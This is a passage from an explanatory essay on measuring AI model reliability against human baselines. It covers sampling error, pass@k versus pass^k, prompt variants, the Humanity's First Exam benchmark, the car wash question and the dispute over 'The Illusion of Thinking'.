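margin = 2.306 × s / √9

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary, and 2.306 is the statistical factor for a sample of nine. The individual scores would have to be public for anyone to calculate s, but we can work out a plausible minimum. Even if all nine people were equally able, luck on 25 questions would make their scores vary with a standard deviation of about 7.4 points (√(0.837 × 0.163 / 25) ≈ 0.074). Real differences in ability would add to this.

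| Assumed standard deviation | Margin | Range for the population's average |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 points (equal ability) | ± 5.7 points | 78.0% to 89.4% |
| 10 points | ± 7.7 points | 76.0% to 91.4% |
| 15 points | ± 11.5 points | 72.2% to 95.2% |

o1-preview's score is far below all three ranges, so the claim that people did better was well supported in 2024. The scores of Claude Fable and Claude Fable 5.1 are inside all three, so we can't tell from this baseline whether either model is better or worse than the average person. With a standard deviation of 10 points, even Gemini 3 Pro's 76.4% from November 2025 is just inside the range. The models may have caught up with average people about a year before the site changed its title, or they may still be behind. With the same standard deviation, testing about 45 people would reduce the margin of error to 3 points, and testing 100 would reduce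 it to 2.

Excluding one person for careless answers could also change the order. If one of the nine scored 60%, excluding that person would raise the average to 86.7%, just above Claude Fable 5.1.

With a larger sample, people and models would still be tested under different conditions. The models' standard prompt includes instructions to pick "the most realistic answer" and to think step by step. The first instruction is a useful hint on questions with misleading wording, so a fair comparison requires giving it to people too.

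The average also gives little information about individual questions. A model that scores 86.6% gets the equivalent of about 29 of the 213 questions wrong. If people find those questions confusing too, the model has no special weakness. But if nearly everybody solves them, SimpleBench still contains the kind of task this method looks for, even though the model's average is higher. One human answer per question isn't enough to tell which is the case. Getting 29 answers for each question would take about 6,200 answers, or roughly 250 people at 25 questions each.

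### Questions that are hard for models but not for people

A Japanese quiz app publishes the share of players who got each question right, which is the kind of data SimpleBench lacks. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) gave 3,968 questions from the app to three models. The best model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, answered 95.0% correctly, while the players averaged 41.6%.

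These two figures don't show that GPT-4o is more than twice as good as an average person at the quiz. The app's players compete to press a buzzer and may answer before they have seen the whole question, while GPT-4o saw all of it. The players' skill is also unknown. Sugiura and colleagues tried to imitate the buzzer by cutting the questions short. GPT-4o scored 76.0% with the first half of the text and 44.2% with the first quarter, which is still slightly above the players' score. But players choose when to press, whereas a fixed cut can fall before or after the decisive clue.

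The more useful result is that a feature of the questions made a large difference to the model and almost none to people.

| Does the answer have a Wikipedia entry? | Questions | GPT-4o | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own article | 3,042 | 96.6% | 41.9% |
| Redirect to another article | 486 | 92.2% | 41.1% |
| None | 440 | 87.3% | 40.5% |

GPT-4o's error rate rose from 3.4% to 12.7% when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while the players' rose only from 58.1% to 59.5%. The buzzer doesn't explain this contrast, because the players in all three groups worked under the same rules. Sugiura and colleagues conclude that Wikipedia is a major source of the models' knowledge, though they add that answers with an entry may be more common words. Grading may also account for part of the gap. Answers without an entry have more alternative spellings, and the researchers used GPT-4o to decide which spellings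 to accept. Before that step, GPT-4o scored only 61.5% on these questions.

They also report that models have more trouble than people do with questions whose answer is a number, such as how many US states have a coastline. The evidence for GPT-4o is weak, since it got only 11 of 141 such questions wrong (92.2% correct).

One question asks for the portable light, used for camping, whose name comes from the Ancient Greek word for "torch". The answer is "lantern", which 67% of players got right, but GPT-4o often replied "torch". The players who missed it may have pressed the buzzer too soon. To find more questions like this, a task writer could sort the collection by the players' success rate and run the easiest ones on a current model. If the model fails any, the writer would then need to test those on ordinary people, with the whole question on the screen and no buzzer.

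## Testing the model with repeated runs and variants

A tester may want to know whether a model can do a task at all or whether it does the task correctly every time, and the answers can differ a lot. On Humanity's First Exam, the benchmark with the mug question, the five best models all score 100% when one success is enough but average 85.8% when every attempt must succeed.

To show that a model can't do a task, the tester has to give it a fair chance, with plenty of room to reason, suitable tools and several attempts. To show that people can't rely on the model, the tester should use the settings those people use and repeat the task many times.

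### The model and its settings

A reader can't repeat a test, or check a claim about a model's performance, without the model's full version name and the date. The product names "ChatGPT" and "Claude" have each covered many different models, and a company can also change a model without renaming it. For example, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a user who found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra nearly unusable at first and good after an update, though this is one person's impression.

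Most frontier models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they reason before answering. Changing it can change which model ranks first. According to thezvi, Claude Fable 5.2 leads a widely used index of test scores at its maximum setting but only ties with its rivals at the next setting down. Maximum effort is the better choice for testing what a model is able to do, because a failure at low effort may only show that the model answered too quickly. If the aim is to warn users about failures, the default setting is more suitable, since few users change it.

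If a model gets a letter-counting question wrong at a low effort setting, the tester should try a higher one before calling this a weakness. A miscount in a photograph is more likely to persist at the higher setting, since Kelly and colleagues found that extra effort helps much less with pictures.

The harness matters at least as much. Running code helped most models on Blind-Spots-Bench but hurt GPT-5.4. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with one harness and 100% with another. A harness can also cause failures that the model would otherwise avoid. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a Robocurve experiment in which OpenAI's Astra directed robot arms to stand three bottles upright. Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software, and in all 10 with new software that let it adjust the arms' speed and send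 several commands at once. Chance alone would produce a difference in success rate this large only about 3% of the time. The median time also fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Someone who saw only the first ten attempts might have blamed the model for all five failures.

Testing without tools shows what the model does by itself, and testing with them shows what a user of the finished product gets. Both are legitimate, as long as the tester reports whether the model had tools and which ones.

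The exact prompt belongs in the report too, including any hints, such as the one SimpleBench gives, and any system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's question). *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that applies psychological testing methods to language models, finds that small changes in a prompt's form, syntax or order of answer options can systematically shift the output.

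### The number of runs

If a model answers the same question correctly in five of six runs, its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. Its pass@4 and pass^4 are less obvious, because they concern four runs and the tester has six. The solution is to consider every possible choice of four runs from the six. With n runs, of which c are correct, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

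where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. There are 15 ways to choose four runs from six. Five of them avoid the one wrong run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. All 15 include at least one correct run, so pass@4 is 100%.

| Correct runs out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
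| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that is right in three of six runs gets a perfect pass@4 and a pass^4 of zero. If it is right in five of six, its pass^4 is 33%, but raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%. That shortcut overstates pass^k on average, and the error is largest when there are few runs.

Six runs are enough to expose a frequent failure but not a rare one. If a model fails a task half the time, five runs give a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Reaching the same chance takes 14 runs at an error rate of 20%, 59 at 5%, and 299 at 1%. Six correct runs out of six are therefore weak evidence of reliability, since a model with an error rate of 39% would get that result about one time in twenty.

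Testers can reduce the randomness in many models' word choices. Repeated runs then give the same answer more often, but that answer may be wrong. A tester who changes this setting should report it, because answers may be less consistent in a product that uses the default.

### The number of variants

Repeating one prompt shows how consistently the model answers it, but not whether the model fails because it lacks the skill the task needs or because of something peculiar to the wording or picture. To find that out, the tester needs variants, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the skill the same. A variant of the mug question might ask about unlit candles on a cake, or show the same number of mugs in a different arrangement.

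Suppose two models get six runs at each of four prompts, with these invented results:

| | Original | New wording | New objects | New layout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 18 of 24 |
| Model B | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 18 of 24 |

Models A and B both have a pass@1 of 75%. Model A has trouble with one prompt, and a tester who tried only that prompt would have concluded that the model can't do the task. Model B is unreliable at the skill itself, which a tester who ran each prompt only once could easily have missed.

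Rewording alone can make a large difference to a model's score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that surface changes to questions from MMLU, a well-known set of multiple-choice exam questions, lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in law. The paper takes this as evidence that the original scores came partly from familiarity with the published wording. The drop may instead have occurred because some of the new versions were less clear, especially in law, where a small change of wording can alter the answer. The tester should therefore have people answer the variants as well as the original.

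Text is easy to vary. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes ReliabilityBench, a 2024 benchmark with 27 text-only versions of the prompt for each of 401 questions, or 10,827 prompts. A new picture takes more work because somebody has to make or find it and check that it has only one right answer, so a test with many pictures will usually have fewer variants.

### How Google DeepMind built Humanity's First Exam

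Humanity's First Exam uses both repeated runs and variants. Google DeepMind released it on 24 November 2026 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests and benchmarks. Its designers started from failures shared on social media, but left out requests to draw pictures because written answers are easier to grade objectively.

They then wrote new questions, called seeds, and reviewers judged each one by three yes-or-no criteria:

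- **Simplicity:** someone can easily explain both the task and how the model fails it.
- **Relatability:** people can easily solve it with common sense or perception, without expert knowledge.
- **Shock value:** a frontier model's failure seems absurd given what else the model can do.

A seed had to meet all three requirements, and at least one of five models had to fail it at least once in four runs. The team did this filtering in May and June 2026 with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

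Choosing questions for their shock value makes sense for a benchmark that grew out of viral failures, but it means the questions aren't a random sample of what people ask chatbots. A dull question that a model often gets wrong, such as which of two nearly identical invoices is older, might not have qualified.

Kelly and colleagues report that 321 seeds passed. The finished benchmark has 136 families, each with a seed and three variants, for a total of 544 prompts. The families are spread unevenly across 20 abilities. Constraint satisfaction, such as obeying an instruction not to use a certain word, has 13 families. General arithmetic has three, and causal reasoning has only two, which is too few to learn much about a model's ability there.

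Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 79 families have pictures and 57 have text only. DeepMind published 112 of the prompts and kept the other 432 private.

DeepMind also opened a three-week Kaggle contest for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, with a deadline of 15 December and $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise as prizes. The winning entries may influence later versions of the benchmark, so they will need to be tested on people, just as any other candidate task would.

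### How the models scored

DeepMind tested 18 models, including frontier models and smaller, faster ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each model answered every prompt six times, with no system prompt, web search or code. The main score is family pass^4, under which a model passes a family of four prompts only if it answers each prompt correctly four times, for a total of 16 correct answers.

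Among the five best models, whose pass@1 was 96% to 98%, family pass^4 ranged from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2, outside the top five, scored 73.7%. The lowest score was 18.6%, although all 12 models that Kelly and colleagues single out as representative solved at least 98.5% of families when one success was enough. The lowest-scoring model could evidently do nearly all the tasks, but it seldom solved one every time.

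These scores have a margin of error because 136 families is a fairly small sample. DeepMind estimates the margin with the bootstrap, which draws 136 families at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, calculates the score, and does this 10,000 times to see how much the result varies. It draws whole families because four variants of one task aren't four independent pieces of evidence. A simpler calculation gives GPT-6.2 Astra a margin of about 4.5 points either way, so a lead of one or two points on such a test is little evidence that one model is better than another.

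Visual perception errors account for 73% of wrong answers, including 31% from misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% from miscounting objects. The 73% partly reflects the choice of questions, since 58% of the prompts include a picture. If all the other wrong answers came from text prompts, models would make 73% of their mistakes on the 316 picture prompts and 27% on the 228 text prompts, so their error rate would be about twice as high with pictures. The true ratio is likely higher, because some of the other mistakes probably happened on picture prompts too.

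### Why the mistakes cluster

If a model has a 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly, and its errors are independent, its chance of 16 correct answers in a row is

0.97^16 ≈ 61%

If errors were independent, a model at 96% would have a family pass^4 of 52%, and one at 98% would have 72%. The five best models all scored above this, with the lowest at 80.5%.

This happens because the errors are concentrated in a few families, so fewer families fail than if the errors were spread evenly. Suppose a model never errs on 90% of families and gets 70% of its answers right on the rest. Its pass@1 is 97% (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 70%). It passes all of the first group and almost none of the second, so its family pass^4 is about 90%.

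GPT-6.2 Astra's results show how strong this clustering is. Its pass@1 was 97.8%, which means about 72 wrong answers in 3,264 runs (544 prompts, six runs each). It lost the equivalent of about ten of the 136 families, but would have lost about 41 if those mistakes had been scattered at random.

No whole number of families out of 136 gives 92.4% (125 families would be 91.9% and 126 would be 92.6%), so DeepMind must be giving some families partial credit. It probably uses the estimate for six runs described above, under which a family loses at least two thirds of its credit for a single wrong answer. If so, all of Astra's roughly 72 mistakes were in 11 to 15 families. It got 20% to 27% of its answers wrong in those families and made no mistakes in the other 121 to 125.

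One practical lesson is to measure pass^k directly instead of calculating it from pass@1. Here, the calculation would have given Astra a family pass^4 of 70%, 22 points too low.

Clustering also affects how to divide a limited number of runs. If one family in ten is weak, a tester who tries only 10 families has a 35% chance of missing every weak one. With 40 families, that chance falls to 1.5%. If the model errs on a quarter of runs in a weak family, four runs have a 68% chance of showing at least one error. It's therefore better to start with a few runs each of many different tasks, then do many more runs of the tasks the model failed.

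A single wrong answer is also more informative than the low average error rate suggests. If Astra gets one prompt wrong, the chance that it will get another prompt from the same family wrong is at least about 20%, compared with 2.2% for a prompt chosen at random. The wrong answer may still be a fluke, but the same family is a good place to look for more failures.

Clustering can help or hurt users depending on what they use the model for, and they can't tell which from the average error rate. Rojas warns that a model with a pass@1 of 96% to 98% can fail most jobs with many steps. If errors were independent and each step succeeded 97% of the time, the model would fail most jobs of 23 or more steps. But a job with steps like those in Astra's 121 clean families might run without trouble, while one that depends repeatedly on a weak skill could fail within the first few steps.

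### How people did on the same questions

Kelly and colleagues describe the benchmark as a set of elementary tasks that most people can complete. According to Faisal, at least three of four independent raters answered each seed correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If all four raters answered all 136 seeds, that average implies that all four were right on 86 seeds and three were right on each of the other 50.

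People therefore scored lower than the five best models, whose pass@1 was at least 96%. The comparison isn't exact, because the models' figure covers the variants as well as the seeds. Requiring three of four raters to succeed would also tend to raise the human average, because it removes seeds on which the raters did badly. Still, these figures don't support the idea that ordinary people beat the best models on these questions overall.

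People's 90.8% and the models' 85.8% also shouldn't be compared directly, because the first is for one answer and the second is for 16 in a row. If people had a 90.8% chance of getting each answer right, and their errors were independent, they would get all 16 right only 21% of the time, not much more often than the weakest model. Their errors probably cluster too, so they would do better than that, but nobody has measured how much better. Asking a person the same question four times wouldn't work, since they would remember their answer. A fairer test would have each person answer each of the four prompts in a family once, and compare the share who get all four right with the model's chance of doing the same.

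Four raters are also too few to show that any one question is easy. A question that only 70% of people can solve still has a 65% chance of getting at least three correct answers out of four. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that reliable comparisons generally need more than ten raters per question. That study looked at matters of opinion, such as whether a comment is toxic, where researchers want to measure disagreement as well. When only the majority answer matters, it is better to have a few raters on each of many questions, according to the study. Four raters are therefore enough for a sensible check on the answer to a mug count, but too few to measure how many people get it right.

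Of the five models used to filter the questions, two came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, so the benchmark probably contains more questions that exploit weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models. This could have helped OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol take the first two places, although they may well be the most reliable models. For the same reason, the fact that Google's models didn't come first on Google's own test isn't good evidence that the test is neutral.

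Most press coverage has repeated the results without questioning them, but Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, points out that easy questions are a small part of what people use chatbots for and that the rankings may change with the reasoning settings. The second point matters more for choosing a model, because a small lead could disappear once both models run at settings the buyer can afford.

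### What a tester can claim

"The model can't do this" and "the model doesn't always do this" need different evidence, and so do the corresponding claims of success.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The model can't do the task | Wrong in nearly all runs on every variant, with high reasoning effort and suitable tools |
| The model can do the task | Right clearly more often than guessing would achieve, on several variants |
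| The model doesn't do it every time | Some wrong answers in new runs, at the settings people use |
| The model does it every time | No wrong answers in a large number of runs and variants, at the settings people use |

Nobody can fully prove the last claim. If all 300 runs are correct, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1% for tasks like those tested, but not that it is zero.

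Pass@k can also overstate what a model can do, because repeated guesses are likely to include a correct one. If a picture shows between one and six mugs and a model picks a number at random, it has a 52% chance of being right at least once in four runs and a 95% chance in 16. Faisal describes the lenient score on Humanity's First Exam as solving a family "at least once" but doesn't say whether that takes one correct answer in the whole family or one for each prompt. The difference hardly matters for the five best models, because a pass@1 of 96% or more is far above what guessing would produce, but it could matter a good deal for the weaker models.

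One wrong reply from GPT-6.2 Astra about a photo of four steamless mugs would therefore not justify the headline "AI can't count coffee mugs". Astra solved every family at least once. If it then miscounted the mugs in a quarter of new runs and did about as badly with unlit candles, the tester could report that it often miscounts objects that lack some visible feature.

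## Telling a weakness in the model from a fault in the question

A model can get a question wrong on every run and still have the ability that the writer wanted to test. Suppose a photograph shows a wall clock at 3:40, and the question is "What time is it?" A wrong answer could come from any of these causes:

- a missing ability, if the model can't read the hands of a clock
- a careless default, if it replies 10:10 because most clocks in advertisements show that time
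- a reasonable but different reading, if it gives the current time instead
- a limit of the test, if the harness shrank the picture until the hands blurred

The writer has found a weakness in the first two cases, but in the other two the question or the test needs fixing.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's competence, which is what it knows, from its performance, which is what it does when tested. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim", so the slip is a failure of performance. Someone who speaks only English can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because they lack the competence.

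The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction. He takes his method from the study of infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but they may have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed babies objects resting on a surface or floating in the air, the babies stared longer at the floating ones, which suggests they expected these to fall.

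A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees who grow up near people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words but never the grammar.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. For example, some image-recognition programs had to pick from a fixed list of labels that didn't include "meaningless pattern". They gave some patterns of visual noise labels that seemed absurd, such as "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, the people's choices matched the programs' more often than chance would predict.

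Other failures remained after this kind of check. Image networks of the time were very bad at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Because the pictures were simple and people and networks chose between the same two answers, Firestone concludes that these networks really did differ from people.

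*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models. One risk is that a model's defenders can always suggest another constraint to explain a failure away. Firestone accepts that another test might reveal a hidden ability, but points out that each fair test a machine fails leaves fewer alternative explanations.

### Six checks on a wrong answer

Five of the checks change what the model receives.

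| Check | If the answer becomes right | If the answer stays wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change one feature, such as an object or a number | That feature contributed to the failure | Look for the cause elsewhere |
| Remove the misleading cue | The model has the ability, but the cue triggers a default answer | The cue isn't the main cause |
| Ask the model to restate the goal before it answers | The model had the information but wasn't using it | A sensible but different goal points to an unclear question, while a correct goal points to trouble applying it |
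| Offer a neutral hint, such as "Check your answer" | The first answer was probably careless | A missing ability becomes more likely |
| Try an easier version | The size or length of the task is the obstacle | The model lacks the basic ability or misunderstands the question |

The sixth check is to give the question to ordinary people and ask how they understood it. If nearly all of them answer correctly, the question is probably sound. If many give the same wrong answer as the model, the question is hard or unclear for people too, and their explanations can show which.

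Each check needs repeated runs. Hints also need a control, since a hint may push the model from one fixed answer to another. The writer can test this by giving the same hint with a slightly altered question for which the model's original answer is correct.

### The car wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, even though the car has to be there.

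Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models, then tried the question on 53 of them, as Wunderlich describes in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning, with no system prompt and default settings. On a single run, 42 models chose "walk" and 11 chose "drive". Opper then ran each model ten more times.

| Correct runs out of 10 | Number of models | Examples |
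|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 |

In the single run, 21% of the models answered correctly, close to the 20% of correct answers across the 530 later runs. But the single run was a poor guide to how individual models would do. Only five of the 11 models that first said "drive" said it in all ten of their later runs, and GLM-4.7, which was wrong at first, was right in six of its ten.

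Perplexity's Sonar correctly answered "drive" in its first run, but for the wrong reason. Its reasoning was that walking burns calories, that producing food to replace them takes energy, and that driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less. In the ten later runs it gave much the same reasoning but chose walking each time. A grader who looked only at the first answer would have concluded that Sonar had accounted for the need to have the car at the car wash.

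### How people answered

Wunderlich expected nearly everybody to say drive. But when Rapidata, a company that collects people's judgements online, gave 10,000 people the same question and two options, 71.5% said drive. Seven of the 53 models did better than that in the ten-run test.

The other 28.5% may have clicked carelessly, made the same mistake as the models, or understood the question differently, for example by assuming that the car was already at the car wash. Careless clicking probably doesn't explain all of these answers, because 57% of the participants would have had to guess at random to bring the total down to 71.5%, even if everyone else said drive. Wunderlich reports people's choices but not their reasons, so the poll can't separate the other two explanations. On this evidence, the question falls well short of a 90% standard for tasks that people find easy.

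### Changing the wording

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested which changes to the prompt would correct the answer. Jo used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had failed all ten of Opper's runs, set the distance at 100 metres, and ran each version of the prompt 20 times.

| Added to the question | Runs that said drive |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0% |
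| The role, plus facts about the user, including that the car is in the driveway | 30% |
| The role, plus an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result in order | 85% |
| The role, the facts and the instruction | 95% |
| All of these, plus further background | 100% |

The model still failed 70% of the time when told that the car was in the driveway, even though nobody could then reasonably assume that it was already at the car wash. A different reading of the question therefore can't be the main explanation for this model's failures. Telling the model to state the task helped far more than telling it where the car was. With that instruction but without the facts, it answered correctly in 17 of 20 runs. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct runs, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones.

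After each wrong answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. On the bare question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 then corrected itself in 19 of 20 runs. Jo acknowledges that this hint is leading and that "Are you sure?" would have been a better test. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the 33 models that never gave Wunderlich the correct answer, so the result contradicts his claim that the answer "isn't accessible" to them. Ten runs are also too few to show that a model never gets the answer right.

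How much the instruction helps depends on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 100 correct answers out of 100 with the instruction alone, but was right only 0% to 30% of the time when the instruction was inside a prompt written for a working product. In the better of the two product versions, six of 20 runs said to drive, but only two of those gave the reason, that the car had to be there. Another five runs gave the reason without recommending driving.

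### Questions in pairs

If driving is always the right answer, a model can get full marks just by favouring driving. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each question with one in which the hidden requirement doesn't apply. For instance, someone who wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk.

They also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open-weight models and measured each model's preference for walking as

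s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking. If the need to bring the car decided the answer, the score would stay below zero at every distance. Instead, it fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the car wash only lowered it by a roughly constant amount. Six models favoured walking until the distance reached between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving throughout, but mainly because it had little preference for walking to begin with. It scored only +0.9 for a coffee shop 10 metres away, and the car wash lowered its scores by 2.5 on average, enough to favour driving. When Opper's test required it to explain its choice, the same model answered "drive" in only one of ten runs, so how the question is asked also matters.

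For a broader test, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the right choice, because a couch is too heavy to carry. They measured how often each model chose the more demanding option, such as driving, when it was necessary and when it wasn't.

| | When necessary | When unnecessary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
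| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

The human scores are somewhat inflated because the team used the same ratings to decide which questions to keep. Claude Opus 4.6 looks perfect on the questions that require the more demanding option, but its results on the other half of each pair show that some of this success may come from choosing that option too readily.

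Prompts like Jo's did little on this test. Li and colleagues tried three such prompts on each of four models, including one that asked for the conditions necessary to achieve the goal, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved results, by about 4 points. A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the key resource was missing. With that prompt, DeepSeek R1 chose the more demanding option 31 points more often when it was unnecessary, with almost no change when it was necessary. Jo's study had no gift-card version, so some of its improvement may also have come from a general push towards driving.

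*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) attributes this kind of failure to "elicitation, not competence", meaning that models have the knowledge but don't use it. The team gave 12 models 1,145 requests that contained a hidden impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, along with numbers that could prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time. The team had selected requests that made a model fail, and reported no human baseline.

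To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues returned to cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but gone along with the request. When the prompt revealed the problem, or asked about it without the surrounding story, the models gave a sound answer in over 90% of these cases. This only weakly supports a general claim, because the models had already shown they knew about the problem. The follow-up excluded answers in which a model had noticed nothing wrong, which made up 59.7% of DeepSeek R1's original answers.

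### Newer models on the car wash question

The evidence on newer models is thin. Claude Opus 4.8 said to drive, for the right reason, but it answered only once, in a one-model round of Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*. In a larger round of that poll, 36 of 49 votes were for walking. Opper's *AI Roundtable Open Poll* let 35 models answer in their own words, and 22 said to walk while 12 said to drive. The two larger polls are undated and mix strong and weak models, so they don't show how often current frontier models fail.

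The question is also famous enough for newer models to have learned the answer. In July 2026, Li and colleagues tested ten models on similar but less familiar questions, and the models still had trouble. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, they answered "drive" in only 46% of runs on average.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported a failure that critics blamed on the test. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes

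2^n − 1 moves

so 3 discs take 7 moves and 10 discs take 1,023. Another puzzle has pairs of actors and agents crossing a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The models had to list all the moves.

Each model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disc tower (31 moves) almost every time, but models began to fail at around 8 discs (255 moves). Near the point of collapse, they also reasoned less as the puzzles grew, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

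*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, argues that the failures mostly reflect the design of the experiment. The clearest fault is in the river puzzle, which has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The test still counted every attempt at those versions as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. But the impossible puzzles can't explain the collapse, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs. That version can be solved in 11 moves, and the model went wrong after about four.

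Lawsen also points to the output limit, which was 64,000 tokens for Claude and DeepSeek. At about 10 tokens per move, a full solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens for 12 discs and 82,000 for 13, so those models couldn't write out solutions for 13 or more discs. The limit can't explain failures at 8 discs, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early to keep their answers short, quoting one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

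This may explain some failures, but a list that stops early can still be correct up to that point, and Shojaee and colleagues report errors partway through. With 12 discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made an error before move 50, although it got past move 100 with 10 discs.

Lawsen then changed the form of the answer by asking for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. Several models did this with "very high accuracy", though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm conclusions. The result shows that the models could write down the procedure, but not that they could carry it out. They may also have memorised the program, because the Tower of Hanoi is a very common programming exercise.

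Another objection concerns Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the grader accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions had to do more work than the grading required.

After these corrections, it still appears that the reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a known procedure over hundreds of written steps, and that they failed at least one short, solvable puzzle. The scores on the impossible river crossings aren't useful evidence. The suggestion of a fundamental barrier has little support, because the experiment tested only a few models, without tools, on four kinds of puzzle.

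### Could an average person do the long versions?

Shojaee and colleagues didn't test people on these puzzles. For a rough estimate, suppose a person knows the method, takes five seconds to write each move, and gets each one right 99.5% of the time, with independent errors.

| Discs | Moves | Time | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 35 seconds | 97% |
| 5 | 31 | 2.6 minutes | 86% |
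| 8 | 255 | 21 minutes | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 85 minutes | 0.6% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 46 hours | practically zero |

People would do better with real discs, because they could see the position and take back a bad move. But the models had no discs, so Firestone's approach would have people write out the moves too, with scratch paper for their reasoning. He also warns against comparing a machine in poor conditions with a person at their best.

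Under these assumptions, most people would fail at 8 discs, about where the models began to fail. Average people therefore can't easily solve the long towers, and the short ones were easy for the models too. The 11-move river crossing is a better candidate because it is short and the models failed it. But it is a classic brain-teaser that many people may fail too.

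## What happens to a test after it is published

Models seldom keep failing a task for long after the failure is published. Newer models can count the r's in "strawberry", language models mastered the Winograd schemas within ten years, and the best SimpleBench score roughly doubled in two years.

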